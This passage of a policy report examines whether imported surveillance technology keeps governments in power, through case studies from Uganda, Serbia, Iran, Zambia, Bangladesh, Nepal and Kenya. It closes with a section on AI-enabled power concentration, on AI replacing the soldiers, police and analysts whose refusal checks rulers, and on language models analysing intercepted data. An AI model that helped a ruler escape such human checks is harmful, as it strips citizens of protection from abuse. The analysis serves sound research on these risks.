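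The police planned to use the footage in court against the second man. It would be useful evidence about the attack, but how the police found the first man would matter more for this report, and that would not necessarily come out at trial.

This arrest is also a poor example of political repression, because police in any country would look for someone who hit an officer with a hammer. Cases of people accused only of protesting are more troubling. Human Rights Watch documented arbitrary arrests and unlawful detention of alleged protesters in this period, but did not trace individual arrests to a camera match.

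Campaigners make broader claims. In IPS's *AI* (2026), Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the Institute of Development Studies report on eleven African countries, says that Uganda uses facial recognition to identify and monitor critics even after protests have ended. Enanga's statement supports this for November 2020. According to Kisakye, Unwanted Witness suggests that the state follows people on camera and then puts spyware on their phones. The state appears to have both tools, but its 2018 operation against Wine shows only the use of spyware, and in their published remarks neither campaigner names anyone targeted with both.

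### The Russian number plates

Uganda later bought a system that could follow people more reliably than cameras. In 2021 it signed a deal with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, to put a tracking device with a SIM card on every vehicle. Human Rights Watch reported that police would be able to track all registered vehicles in real time. Kimathi puts the deal at $257 million, about twice the price of the Huawei cameras.

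The tracking system could be a serious threat to organisers, because it works outside the cities and doesn't need a clear view of a face, but it may not do much yet. Otafiire called it useless, and Katumba, who was transport minister when the government signed the deal, was unsure whether it was connected to the police cameras.

The restrictions on parliament's scrutiny of the deal are more worrying than anything known about how the trackers work. A committee concluded in 2023 that the government had not properly investigated the company. The deputy speaker then assigned a second inquiry to a classified committee and allowed only that committee, the security minister, the speaker and the president to see its report. This secrecy weakened parliament's oversight of the government even before the equipment had identified anyone.

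### The 2026 election

Museveni won a seventh term in January 2026 with 71.65 percent of the vote to Wine's 24.72 percent, according to DW. The authorities had shut down the internet two days before the vote. The Citizen's *Uganda partially restores internet after Museveni election win* reported that observers from the African Union and regional bodies criticised the shutdown and the army's involvement.

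Wine said that soldiers and police had raided his home, cut the power and disabled some of his security cameras. The police denied it. He went into hiding and fled to the United States in late January, according to The Observer's *Why key opposition figures fled Uganda* (2026). He is one of the best-known people in Uganda, and the police have more than 5,000 cameras, so his escape suggests that the network does not make hiding impossible. This is only weak evidence about the cameras, because he may have kept away from towns or the government may have been content to see him go.

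The repression that followed relied mostly on soldiers. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) reports that between mid-June and mid-July 2026, security forces unlawfully seized at least five critics of Museveni and his son, who commands the armed forces, and the army besieged the country's largest independent media company until it stopped operating. Human Rights Watch also reported that in July soldiers dragged Muwanga Kivumbi, a deputy leader of Wine's party, from his car at a police roadblock, and that the authorities held him in an unknown place for 19 days. Facial recognition adds little against people like these, because they are famous and the army knows where they live.

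People clearly did some of the surveillance too. Sources told The Observer that soldiers had been hanging around the home of another opposition politician before she fled. In the Reuters Institute's *How Ugandan reporters managed to cover the latest election*, journalists describe working under constant surveillance, but a reporter who feels watched can rarely tell whether a camera, a phone tap or a man across the street is responsible.

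Cameras could matter more for ordinary protesters, whom the police do not already know. They may have deterred some people in 2026, since it was widely known what had happened after the 2020 protests. But the earlier crackdown had also killed 54 people, and fear of being shot could easily have kept people off the streets. The government had also reinstated trials of civilians in military courts, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026). This changed what people faced after an arrest, regardless of how the police had found them.

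### Serbia: cameras that may not recognise anyone

Unlike Uganda's authorities, Serbia's said that they had not deployed facial recognition software, though they acknowledged that their Huawei cameras could use it.

The date of Serbia's surveillance deal with Huawei is uncertain. Biometric Update's *Serbia's surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit* places the contract in 2017, while *A Disturbing Marriage*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, says officials announced the purchase in 2019. The public may have learned of the contract two years after it was signed. Campaigners pieced together the project from pages on Huawei's website, and those pages disappeared after the campaigners publicised their findings.

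In 2019, the plan was for 1,000 cameras at 800 locations in Belgrade, according to ANSA-AP (2019). RFE/RL (2022) reported that by 2022 the government planned about 8,000 across Serbia. According to CEPA, the network also spread to main roads, police cars and officers' body cameras.

Serbian law became the main obstacle. The data protection law requires the police to assess the risks of such a system before using it, and in 2019 the data protection commissioner found the interior ministry's assessment inadequate. The government then tried to create a clear legal basis for biometric surveillance in a new police law, but withdrew drafts in 2021 and 2022 after public criticism. Its repeated attempts to change the law suggest that it was not confident that existing police powers were sufficient, though supporters of the cameras could still argue that they were.

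Opponents suspect that the police used facial recognition anyway. Some protesters received fines by post and said nobody had checked their identity at the protest. RFE/RL saw dozens of these fines. Official documents confirm the fines, but the use of facial recognition is an inference. Police could also have recognised regular protesters by sight, found them in videos on social media or read their number plates. To distinguish between these explanations, a court would need to make the police disclose how they identified each person.

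Opposition groups had already alleged in 2019 that police were leaking protest footage to pro-government media, which published it with participants' identities, according to ANSA-AP. The police denied it. President Aleksandar Vučić boasted that the police could count "each head" at a demonstration. Counting a crowd does not require facial recognition, though the remark may still have frightened people.

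### Serbia's student protests and phone spyware

In November 2024 a concrete canopy collapsed at the railway station in Novi Sad and killed at least 15 people. Many Serbs blamed corruption in the station's renovation, and students led protests that continued through 2025.

The strongest evidence of imported technology in this crackdown concerns phones. In December 2024 a forensic investigation by Amnesty International found that Serbian authorities had used equipment from the Israeli company Cellebrite to unlock the phones of activists and a journalist, and had installed spyware on some of them. In February 2025 Amnesty reported that the authorities had used a Cellebrite product to break into a student protester's phone. Index on Censorship's *On the ground in Serbia* (December 2025) described protesters still facing intimidation and spyware on their phones.

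This imbalance in the evidence exists partly because spyware leaves traces on the victim's device, where an independent laboratory can find them, but a facial recognition search leaves traces only in the police's records. We should therefore expect to know more about spyware than about facial recognition even if the police use both equally, so the lack of a proven camera match in Serbia is only weak evidence that the software is off.

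Spyware and facial recognition also serve different purposes. Police in these cases unlocked phones in their possession, so they already knew who the owners were. Spyware could then reveal the owner's contacts and plans. Facial recognition would help police identify the tens of thousands of people in the crowd whom they did not know.

Any deterrent effect the cameras had was too small to prevent Serbia's largest protests in years. The prime minister announced his resignation in January 2025, and in March police estimated that more than 100,000 people had gathered in Belgrade. Independent counters put the crowd at around 300,000.

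### Iran: number plates and headscarves

Iran's clearest use of cameras has been against women who do not wear a headscarf. Going bareheaded became one of the most common ways to defy the government after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022.

Shortly before Amini's death, the head of the state body that promotes religious virtue announced that the government planned to use facial recognition on public transport. In April 2023 the police said they would use cameras in streets and other public places to identify unveiled women and send them warnings by text message.

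Two months later a police spokesman gave figures for enforcement against women in cars. The police had sent almost one million warnings, ordered about 133,000 vehicles off the road temporarily, confiscated 2,000 and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. These figures come from the police, who had a reason to exaggerate. Even half the reported number of warnings would be about 8,000 a day.

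Of the three countries, Iran provides the strongest evidence that technology did something ordinary policing could not. No police force could stop that many cars in person. Sending drivers a text message also avoids street confrontations like the one that led to Amini's death and set off the protests.

Iranian officials had promised a nationwide facial recognition system, but the technology was mostly number-plate recognition, so a father or husband could receive a warning about a woman who had borrowed his car. In March 2025 the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran described an app called Nazer, which police and approved members of the public could use to report a vehicle carrying an unveiled woman. The mission also reported facial recognition software at the gate of a Tehran university and drones used to look for unveiled women. These findings show facial recognition at particular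 sites, not nationwide.

### How much of Iran's system was imported

Iran bought important parts of its surveillance apparatus abroad. Reuters reported in 2012 that ZTE had agreed in 2010 to supply Iran's main telephone company with a system that could monitor calls and internet traffic. The Chinese camera maker Tiandy sold to Iranian security forces. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to Tiandy, partly because it had helped Iran's Revolutionary Guard obtain American components.

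The parts of the system that turn an image into a punishment are largely Iranian, including the vehicle register, identity cards that store facial images, the Nazer app and the courts. A ban on foreign cameras would therefore have removed only part of the system, and number-plate recognition is old enough that Iran could probably have built it or bought it elsewhere. Greitens's testimony that Chinese tools strengthened political control in Iran is plausible for network monitoring, but the headscarf campaign is not good evidence for it while the maker of the cameras is unknown.

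The campaign also failed to restore compliance. Many women in Tehran continued to go bareheaded despite a million warnings, and in December 2024 the government held back a harsher headscarf law that parliament had passed. The rule may have remained unenforceable because so many women were breaking it that each one's risk of serious punishment stayed low.

Mass protests began again in late December 2025, this time over the collapse of the currency. In January 2026 the authorities cut off the internet and security forces killed more than 3,000 people, by the government's own count. Rights monitors counted tens of thousands of arrests. Cameras may have helped identify some of those arrested, but the total does not show how many, and a government can shoot into crowds and detain people on this scale without using face recognition to identify each person.

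### The three cases compared

| | Uganda | Serbia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it imported** | Huawei cameras, spyware, Russian vehicle trackers | Huawei cameras, Israeli equipment for unlocking phones | Chinese cameras and network monitoring, combined with Iranian registers and a reporting app |
| **Whether it worked** | Cameras partly, with frequent faults; spyware after Huawei staff reportedly helped | Phone tools yes; officials said recognition was not deployed | Number-plate enforcement yes, on a large scale; facial recognition at some sites |
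| **Whom it targeted** | Bobi Wine's circle in 2018; protesters and rioters in 2020 | Activists, journalists and student protesters | Unveiled women; use against other protesters is unclear |
| **Evidence on cameras** | Official statement that police used recognition; press count of about 40 arrests from footage | Inference from posted fines; official denial | Official statements and figures; UN findings |
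| **Evidence on phones and networks** | Officials' testimony and leaked police documents; Huawei denies it | Forensic analysis of victims' phones | Press report of the ZTE contract, which shows capability and not use |
| **Would ordinary policing have done the same?** | Mostly yes in 2020, and almost entirely in 2026 | Probably for the fines; not for the contents of locked phones | No for mass warnings to drivers; probably for most protest arrests |
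| **What happened next** | Museveni won again in 2026; Wine fled | Protests grew and the prime minister resigned | Many women still defied the rule; security forces crushed new protests with gunfire in 2026 |

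## Governments that bought surveillance and were still checked or removed

Edgar Lungu's government in Zambia ordered a safe-city system from one Chinese company and a national data network from another, and in August 2021 he lost a presidential election by a wide margin. Governments in Bangladesh and Nepal also acquired a lot of surveillance equipment and then fell to mass protests. Sceptics can cite these cases as evidence that the technology doesn't entrench anybody, but the strength of that evidence depends on what each government had working when it was challenged, and Lungu did not have much.

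### Zambia: cameras that came too late

The safe-city system came from ZTE, and AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project* describes long delays in the project. The home affairs ministry signed a $210 million contract in January 2013. Lungu, then the minister, had to cancel it that September after a public outcry and allegations of corruption. The government later revived the project and borrowed $178.5 million for it in October 2016, when Lungu was president. In June 2019 a parliamentary committee found that the work was still in its initial stages.

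The command centre opened under Lungu's successor, Hakainde Hichilema, apparently in August 2022. By then four districts had street cameras, according to the Lusaka Times. Some of the Lusaka cameras may have worked before the election, but Lungu never had the finished system.

Huawei's Smart Zambia project was mainly a data centre and a broadband network. *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (Li 2026) reports, from interviews with officials, that the project's surveillance component had stalled by 2019–20 and never went beyond limited pilot zones. Some officials thought Huawei's prices were inflated, citing an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users, or about $200 each. Their objections were about debt and procurement, and hardly at all about surveillance itself. Zambia defaulted on its debt in 2020, and a shortage of money seems to have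 held back the cameras more than privacy concerns did.

If the Wall Street Journal's 2019 investigation is right, Lungu's government had some ability to get into phones and online accounts. According to DW's summary of the investigation, Huawei technicians helped the government break into the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and the police then tracked and arrested them. Huawei and the Zambian government denied this. The surveillance unit had its offices at the telecoms regulator, and officials said they had never used the regulator to spy on citizens, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia denies spying allegations*.

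Even if the story is entirely true, arresting a group of bloggers silences one critical website, while millions of people decide an election by secret ballot. Surveillance could still tilt a close race by scaring off campaigners and reporters, but this race wasn't close.

On polling day the authorities restricted social media, a cruder method than surveillance. NetBlocks' *WhatsApp and social media restricted in Zambia on election day* (2021) recorded that networks restricted WhatsApp in the afternoon and Facebook, Twitter and Instagram about an hour later. The Chapter One Foundation, a Zambian organisation, sued, and the High Court ordered the regulator to restore access, according to Internet Society's *Social media limitations in Zambia*. Voters and a court both checked the government within a few days. Neither had to overcome a working camera network, so the case offers little evidence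 about the effects of one.

### Bangladesh: a crowd too large to arrest

Bangladesh is a better test. The country spent nearly $190 million on at least 160 surveillance technologies between 2015 and 2025, according to a count by the non-profit Tech Global Institute that Dhaka Stream reported. That period includes a year after Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's fall, so her government may have bought slightly less. At least $40 million went on equipment of Israeli origin. One interception system that reached Dhaka in June 2022 cost $5.7 million, according to The Wire.

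The National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre (NTMC), the state's electronic surveillance agency, bought that system. UN investigators found that the centre operated sophisticated equipment and gave the police, military intelligence and other agencies "extensive and unchecked access" to what it collected. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) quotes them in *Surveillance and profiling of protesters under the interim government* (2025). The equipment was mostly for phones and networks, though the authorities also used facial recognition on street cameras.

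In July 2024 student-led protests spread across Bangladesh. Freedom House reports that the authorities arrested over 10,000 protesters, killed hundreds and cut off the internet. The protests continued until Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resigned and fled on 5 August.

The police clearly had no trouble finding people to arrest, but the crowd was too large for them. If a police force can detain 1,000 people a day, each protester's risk of arrest is 20 percent in a crowd of 5,000 and 0.2 percent in a crowd of 500,000. Better recognition software would barely change the second figure, because the police would run out of officers, vans and cells long before they ran out of identified protesters to arrest.

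A government in this position can still shoot into the crowd, but only if it has people willing to shoot. Bangladesh's police were willing, but Reuters reported that on the night before Hasina fled, the army's generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew.

### Nepal: Tibetans and students

Nepal's cameras have worked well against Tibetan refugees protesting in Kathmandu but failed to stop another group of protesters. Associated Press' *US tech enabled China’s surveillance empire* describes thousands of Chinese-made cameras in the capital, many with facial recognition. Most are linked to a command centre where officers can follow a protest as it forms and send alerts to patrol radios. The first safe-city project, in 2016, covered sites including parliament and the prime minister's home.

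Sonam Tashi, a former activist, said that shortly before sensitive dates, such as the anniversary of the 1959 uprising, the police pick up Tibetans they think are likely to protest. Nepal's police magazine confirmed in 2018 that the force was building a system for such preemptive arrests. The once lively Free Tibet movement in Nepal has gone quiet.

Cameras are only part of the reason. Many of these Tibetans have no papers and cannot legally work or open a bank account, China has nearly sealed the border, and about half of the community or more has left. Still, Tibetan protests in Kathmandu are unusually easy to preempt because the community is small, the police know many of the activists, and the protest dates are known in advance.

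The protests of September 2025 were different in all these respects. On 4 September the government banned 26 social media platforms and messaging apps. Young people angry about this and about corruption organised a march over the next three days, largely on the chat platform Discord, where servers opposing the ban grew to tens of thousands of members. Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2025) reconstructs what followed from interviews with 52 people and verified video:

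- **8 September.** Thousands gathered in the morning. They overran the single barricade on the road to parliament, and the police fired on them for about three hours, killing 17 people in Kathmandu. The home minister resigned and the government lifted the ban that evening.
- **9 September.** Much larger violence broke out, some of it by people with no apparent link to the march. Crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes. Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned in the afternoon. The army deployed at around 10 p.m.

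At least 76 people died nationwide over the two days.

The police misjudged how many people would come, according to an officer with knowledge of the operation. They did not fail because they could not identify the organisers, who had a permit and met at the city's usual assembly point. Some organisers planned to hand the police flowers. Organisers believed that many of those who came had never been to a protest before, so a list of known activists would have been little help in predicting the turnout. Membership of the Discord servers was a better guide, but an imperfect one, because joining a server takes much less effort than going to a march.

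It is unclear how the command centre performed that day. If it worked as advertised, officers could watch on screens as the barricade fell, but by then they needed more police on the street.

On the second day of Nepal's Gen Z protests, crowds attacked police stations across Kathmandu and took weapons. The army signalled that it was reluctant to intervene and said the protests were no "national security threat", according to BTI Blog's *Nepal's Gen Z Uprising and the Fight to Rebuild a Broken Democracy* (2025).

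### Blocking the internet

All three governments also restricted the internet. In Nepal, banning online platforms probably hurt the government more than anything else it did before the shooting. An organiser told Human Rights Watch that the ban "triggered us a lot". It gave a grievance to people who might otherwise have ignored a march about corruption. It also didn't stop them from organising, because they reached the banned platforms through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide what a user is connecting to.

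Carter and Carter cite research by the political scientist Anita Gohdes which found that shutdowns also undermine a government's ability to collect good intelligence. A partial ban does this to a lesser degree, since it moves conversations from places the police may already be watching to VPNs and private servers.

The restrictions in Bangladesh and Zambia may still have slowed protesters and opposition campaigners. We can't tell how much worse Hasina would have fared with the internet on. But a government usually can't intercept communications it has cut off, so it can't combine the benefits of interception equipment with those of a shutdown.

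### Kenya: after the crowd goes home

Kenya's government, one of Africa's larger buyers of Chinese surveillance systems, kept power but had to give up a tax bill. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili, 2022) describes Huawei as one of the firms the state brought in for its safe-city programme. The cameras cover Nairobi, where crowds protesting against the bill broke into parliament on 25 June 2024. Police shot some of them dead. The next day, President William Ruto announced that he would not sign the bill.

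Unidentified men had seized several well-known supporters of the protests in the days before. If they meant to preempt the protests, they failed, because the movement had formed within days on social media and did not depend on any of the people seized.

Many more people disappeared after the march. By late December, Kenya's national human rights commission had counted 82 abductions since June. The police denied responsibility. That October, the newspaper Nation reported that security agencies had easy access to call and location records from Safaricom, the largest mobile operator. Safaricom denied this. The abductors could have found people through phone records, an informer or the victims' own posts, since many victims criticised the government under their real names. Street cameras may also have helped, but the reporting points much more towards phones.

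Surveillance is likely to work better after a protest than during it. Suppose a team can trace and seize 20 people a day. On the day of a march by 20,000 people, it can remove one in a thousand. Over the next two months it can seize 1,200, enough to reach every organiser and many others. The police can replay video, phone companies keep their records, and the person they want is now at home and not surrounded by friends. The activists whom Wairagala Wakabi described to the civil society alliance CIVICUS, in an interview that IPS republished, seem to understand this, because they stay away from protests for fear of "later arrest or reprisals".

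Russia's arrests after the Navalny rally and Uganda's after November 2020 fit the same pattern. Nepal is an unusual variation because the police making the arrests worked for the government that the uprising had put in power. By 10 November 2025 they had arrested 423 people over the violence of 9 September. Human Rights Watch doesn't say how the police found them.

Surveillance after a protest only helps a government that is still in power. Ruto's security services had months to look for his critics, partly because he dropped the bill. Hasina and Oli lost power before they had that time. This suggests that the equipment is most useful to a ruler who can survive the first few days by other means, such as a concession or a loyal army.

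Even then, the benefit to the government may not last. Large crowds marched again in Kenya on the first anniversary of the protests, so the abductions had not ended the movement, though they may have kept some people away.

### Costa Rica: a check before any uprising

In February 2020 the government of Costa Rica's president, Carlos Alvarado, published a decree that would have given a presidential data unit access to confidential information held by other public bodies. The unit had already been operating for some time. After an outcry, Alvarado withdrew the decree within days and disbanded the unit. He said the unit had analysed data only to improve public policy. Prosecutors raided his offices before the end of the month.

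This case has only a very loose link to Chinese technology, though people sometimes mention it in that context because Huawei had sold network equipment to Costa Rica's state telephone company. The unit worked with records the state had collected itself, which analysts can do on ordinary computers. The case is also a poor test of entrenchment because Costa Rica's constitution barred Alvarado from running for a second consecutive term.

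The case still shows how little an early check can require. Opponents could read the decree, prosecutors could search the president's offices without his permission, and nobody had to storm a parliament. The Mauritian auditors who could not get the camera leases were in a much weaker position, although Mauritius is also a democracy.

### Which conditions mattered?

Crowd size, speed, new participants, clumsy shutdowns and reluctant soldiers all appear in the accounts of Bangladesh or Nepal. To judge which mattered most, we also need to look at governments that survived similar conditions.

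Iran is the most informative comparison. Its government also faced mass protests and cut off the internet, but its security forces crushed the protests with gunfire in January 2026 and the regime remained in power. Uganda's security forces shot protesters in 2020, and Museveni is still president. In Bangladesh and Nepal, the police also killed many people, but the army held back at the decisive moment. The army's conduct separates these four cases better than any surveillance technology the governments had bought.

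Four cases can't establish a rule, and the army's conduct depends partly on the size of the crowd. Soldiers are probably more reluctant to shoot at a very large protest, because the crowd may include their relatives and because they may soon have to answer to a new government. If surveillance keeps a protest small, the ruler might never have to test the army's loyalty. A study of governments that fell can't detect this benefit to the ruler.

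A president who loses an election can stay in office only if officials falsify the result or refuse to act on it, and street cameras don't help with either. Lungu accepted defeat and handed over power. Surveillance could still have mattered in the months before the vote, while candidates campaigned and journalists reported.

### The governments that did not fall

A defender of the entrenchment argument can reply that these cases are a biased sample. They leave out uprisings that never started because the police found the organisers first, which are much harder to observe than a government's collapse.

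The reply is correct, and a made-up example shows how much it matters. Suppose 100 governments face serious protests, and 80 of them have advanced surveillance. Five of the 20 without it fall (25 percent), as do 12 of the 80 with it (15 percent). At the 25 percent rate, 20 of the 80 would have fallen without surveillance, so it saved eight governments, though nobody could identify which eight. A list of the fallen governments would still make the technology look useless, because 12 of the 17 had it.

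The Associated Press counts at least 150 countries that buy surveillance technology from Chinese companies. With so many buyers, nearly every government that falls will have been a customer, so such cases are weak evidence about whether the technology helps governments keep power.

But the reply only explains why we might miss evidence that surveillance saves governments. Missing evidence is equally consistent with surveillance having no effect. The bias can also lead people to overestimate the effect of surveillance. People often give Huawei cameras some of the credit for keeping Biya and Museveni in power, although both men had ruled for decades without them.

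These cases therefore rule out only the strong claim that a government with modern surveillance can no longer be removed. Testing the weaker claim that surveillance lowers the chance of removal would require a list of all governments over many years, showing which surveillance systems each had working and whether and how it left office. The list would have to include years without protests, because surveillance is partly meant to prevent them. It would also need to record when each system started working. If it used contract dates instead, Zambia would count as a country whose ruler lost power despite a safe-city system, even though the system was unfinished at the time.

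### What the successors kept

Hichilema's government kept the cameras. His home affairs minister, Jack Mwiimbu, said the ZTE project cost too much and that his side would never have considered it. But the project was 98 percent complete, so the government exempted it from a general halt to digital projects, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* (2022).

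The new government cancelled the part of Smart Zambia's second phase where it had not yet spent the loan. In *The China Question in Zambia's Digital Development*, Li reports that officials also questioned expansions that relied heavily on surveillance. The government then lost much of its expertise. By one estimate, it had removed more than 300 civil servants by 2024, and many of the new officials told Li they did not know the projects' history, which makes it hard for them to oversee the contracts.

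The powers to intercept communications grew. Lungu's government had set up a national interception centre under a 2021 law, and the centre continues under the Cyber Security Act of 2025, according to Mukena (2026). The Journal of Democracy reports that the new act requires every internet and communications provider to install equipment for full-time monitoring. The US embassy warned American citizens about the law, and Zambia's government said the embassy had misread it.

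Before the August 2026 election, the authorities used the act, among other measures, against opposition politicians, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Zambia* (2026). Police arrested one party leader over a Facebook post that showed Hichilema in a coffin. The post was public, so they did not need to intercept anything. Hichilema won with 60 percent of the vote, and CIVICUS Lens believes he would probably have won anyway. In 2021 a Zambian court had overruled the government within days of a social media block, but this time the authorities closed the courts the day before the deadline for challenging the result, and the opposition could not get in.

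Voters in Zambia removed their president in 2021, but the state's surveillance powers did not shrink afterward.

Bangladesh's interim government dismissed the head of the NTMC, who was later arrested. DigiBanglaTech's *Surveillance and Sovereignty* reports that the government also decided to abolish the centre, and that a 2025 ordinance permanently banned internet shutdowns and made unauthorised phone tapping a crime. However, an ordinance lapses unless parliament turns it into law, so both measures would last only if the next parliament approved them.

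Closing an agency does not remove its equipment, which other agencies had already been using. A year after Hasina fell, the Tech Global Institute judged that the state's eavesdropping capacity was intact and deeply entrenched, according to Channel i Online's *Is the government still eavesdropping on citizens’ phones?* (2025). The EU asylum agency found little information about surveillance of protesters under the interim government. The new authorities may have been restrained, or few people may have been looking, since the agency's researchers typically have only five to ten days for such a query.

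It is unclear whether Nepal's later governments have kept the cameras. A week after the uprising, Satyal reported that more than 200 police stations had been damaged or destroyed and that the police had lost over 12,000 uniforms and about 275 vehicles. A force in that condition needs new equipment quickly and has little money. China gave Nepal's police their digital radios in 2013, a gift worth $5.5 million, and a retired officer told Associated Press that an envoy from the Chinese embassy used to visit police headquarters with company brochures and ask whether they wanted anything.

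## How surveillance could free rulers from the people who check them

Bangladesh's prime minister fled in 2024 after the army's generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians. Some researchers worry that AI will let future rulers manage without such people. They fear power concentration, a shift of control over the state to fewer people who depend less on the cooperation of others. Applied to imported surveillance, the argument has five steps:

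1. A ruler needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police, analysts and informers.
2. These people can refuse orders, leak secrets or change sides.
3. AI can do part of their work and watch those who remain.
4. A government that cannot build this technology can buy it.
5. Fewer people can therefore hold power, and hold it for longer.

There is strong historical evidence that rulers depend on people who sometimes fail them. Whether AI surveillance changes this is much less certain, because most of the evidence is about controlling the public, not the ruler's own staff.

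### The people a ruler needs

The research organisation Forethought writes in *AI-enabled coups* that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power." Surveillance used to require a great many of these people. According to *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025), East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, or one agent for every 6.5 people counting informers and part-time spies.

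China had about two million uniformed police a decade ago, slightly less than one for every 700 people. That figure understates the size of the system because it leaves out informers. The political scientist Minxin Pei, quoted in Weber's *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), estimates that China has millions of informers and spies and writes that without them "the system could not function".

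A large staff makes secrets hard to keep. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal operation has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. If 10,000 people know, exposure that year is almost certain, but if only 100 know, the chance is about 10 percent. The public learned how Ugandan police read Bobi Wine's messages partly because security officials talked to a newspaper.

The decision to refuse an order depends more on what others do than the decision to leak does, because a soldier faces a court martial if he disobeys alone but may be safe if his whole unit disobeys. The threshold model of protest therefore applies to soldiers too, and a ruler who monitors their phones could stop them from finding out how many others share their doubts.

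### Arresting organisers instead of buying support

Rulers also depend on the public, and many spend money to keep it quiet. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, attributes this spending to a lack of information. A dictator would like to arrest the few radicals who organise protests but doesn't know who they are, because people hide their opinions from a government that punishes dissent. So the dictator pays for public services that benefit everyone. These services give moderates less reason to join the radicals, though they don't win over the radicals themselves.

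Suppose a county has 10,000 residents, 50 of whom would organise protests. Its government can keep most people content by spending $30 per resident on public services, or $300,000 in total. Or it can arrest people, at $2,000 each. If only one in ten of those arrested is an organiser, catching all 50 takes 500 arrests and costs $1 million. If surveillance improves this to one in two, catching them takes 100 arrests and costs $200,000, which makes repression cheaper than public services.

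Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project. Judging by police ministry awards, about 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005 and about 280 had not. Xu compared how county spending changed in the two groups up to 2007. The finished systems raised local spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 percent. The range comes from two methods, one more likely to understate the effect and the other to overstate it. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with finished systems than in the others.

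The second phase put street cameras in about 660 counties and city districts between 2008 and 2012. Political detentions there rose by about 0.1 per county per year, a large increase given that the average was 0.13. By 2017 the gap between these places and the rest had closed. Xu suggests the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or people may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

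The evidence on repression is stronger than the evidence on welfare. Counties that spend more on police may have less left for everything else. Xu rejects this explanation because the reductions in other spending were about 60 percent larger than the increase for security, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two amounts differ. After the cameras went up, the clearest declines were in harvests and hospital beds, while welfare centres and school enrolment did not change. Counties with cameras may have been urbanising faster, which would reduce harvests without any change in how the government treats its citizens.

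Xu also suggests that digital surveillance will make dictators less dependent on human agents and the military. The study does not test this, and one of its results suggests the opposite. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, so the extra local spending went to the ordinary budgets of police, prosecutors and courts. The system seems to have given them more work, at least at first. By contrast, *AI-tocracy* found that Chinese police hired fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition.

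### Stopping an opposition before it forms

Technology helps both sides, because phones that let activists organise also let the police follow them. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, use game theory to work out which effect wins. A government chooses how much effort *r* to put into preventing an opposition from organising. At the same time, the opposition chooses how much effort *p* to put into organising. Prevention succeeds with probability *S*(*r*). If it fails, the opposition brings the government down with probability *G*(*p*), so:

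chance that the government falls = [1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*)

Better technology, *t*, makes effort less burdensome for both the government and the opposition. In the article's worked example, *S*(*r*) = *r* and *G*(*p*) = *p*, and effort lowers the government's payoff by *r*²/2*t* and the opposition's by *p*²/2*t*. Each side chooses the effort that maximizes its payoff, which is *r* = *tp* for the government and *p* = *t*(1 − *r*) for the opposition. The government therefore does more when it expects more effort from the opposition, while the opposition does less when it expects more from the government. Solving the two equations gives *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²).

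| Technology (*t*) | Chance that prevention works | Chance that the opposition wins if prevention fails | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

As technology (*t*) improves, the government always prevents more movements, but its chance of falling rises at first and then declines. Early improvements mostly help the opposition. Past about *t* = 0.58, the government stops so many movements early that it becomes safer. According to the article, the opposition starts to reduce its effort at this point, but under the article's own formulas that happens only at *t* = 1. Between these two values, the opposition increases its effort but becomes less likely to bring down the government.

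This is another reason not to judge surveillance only by the governments that fell. But the model contains no data, and its technology scale has no real-world units, so we can't tell which side of the turning point Uganda or Serbia is on.

Dragu and Lupu's model also treats the government as a single actor. The cost of prevention includes paying and controlling the police, but officers and generals in the model cannot leak files or refuse to shoot. The model therefore supports the claim that technology can protect a government from its opponents, but not that it can free a ruler from checks by subordinates.

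### Watching the internet or shutting it down

Better evidence that surveillance can replace people comes from Syria's civil war. Gohdes (2020) argues in *Repression Technology* that a government can leave the internet on to find particular opponents or shut it down to make organising harder, but a shutdown also cuts off the government's own information.

Gohdes compared records of killings by the Syrian government across places and periods with different levels of internet access. The killings were more targeted where people had access, while more of the violence was indiscriminate where the government slowed or cut the internet. Gohdes adds in a *CPH Tech Policy Brief* (2024) that online surveillance mattered less where the government had its own people in the area. It was most useful in places the regime did not fully control, where informers would have taken years to recruit and might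 have been disloyal.

Part of the pattern probably reflects military planning. The government seems to have timed large shutdowns to coincide with offensives, which would have killed many people indiscriminately whatever the army knew. The brief's other evidence has the same problem, because the shutdowns may not have caused the violence. Iran cut off its internet for about a week in November 2019 while its forces attacked protesters, and national shutdowns around the world tend to accompany more repression.

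Even in the places that best fit the theory, surveillance replaced informers but not soldiers. Syrian President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, when much of its army stopped fighting.

### What language models change

Intercepting messages has long been easier than reading them. East Germany's secret police, for example, collected more than its analysts could process. Language models largely remove that limit. Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), a commentary for Global Voices, identifies this as the main change. Many African governments have kept phone, tax and bank records for decades, but AI turns them into an archive that an official can query in seconds.

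Weber reports that Chinese police use language models to suggest where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system built on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as give advice. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first two cities to adopt it. For now, people set its goals and approve important decisions.

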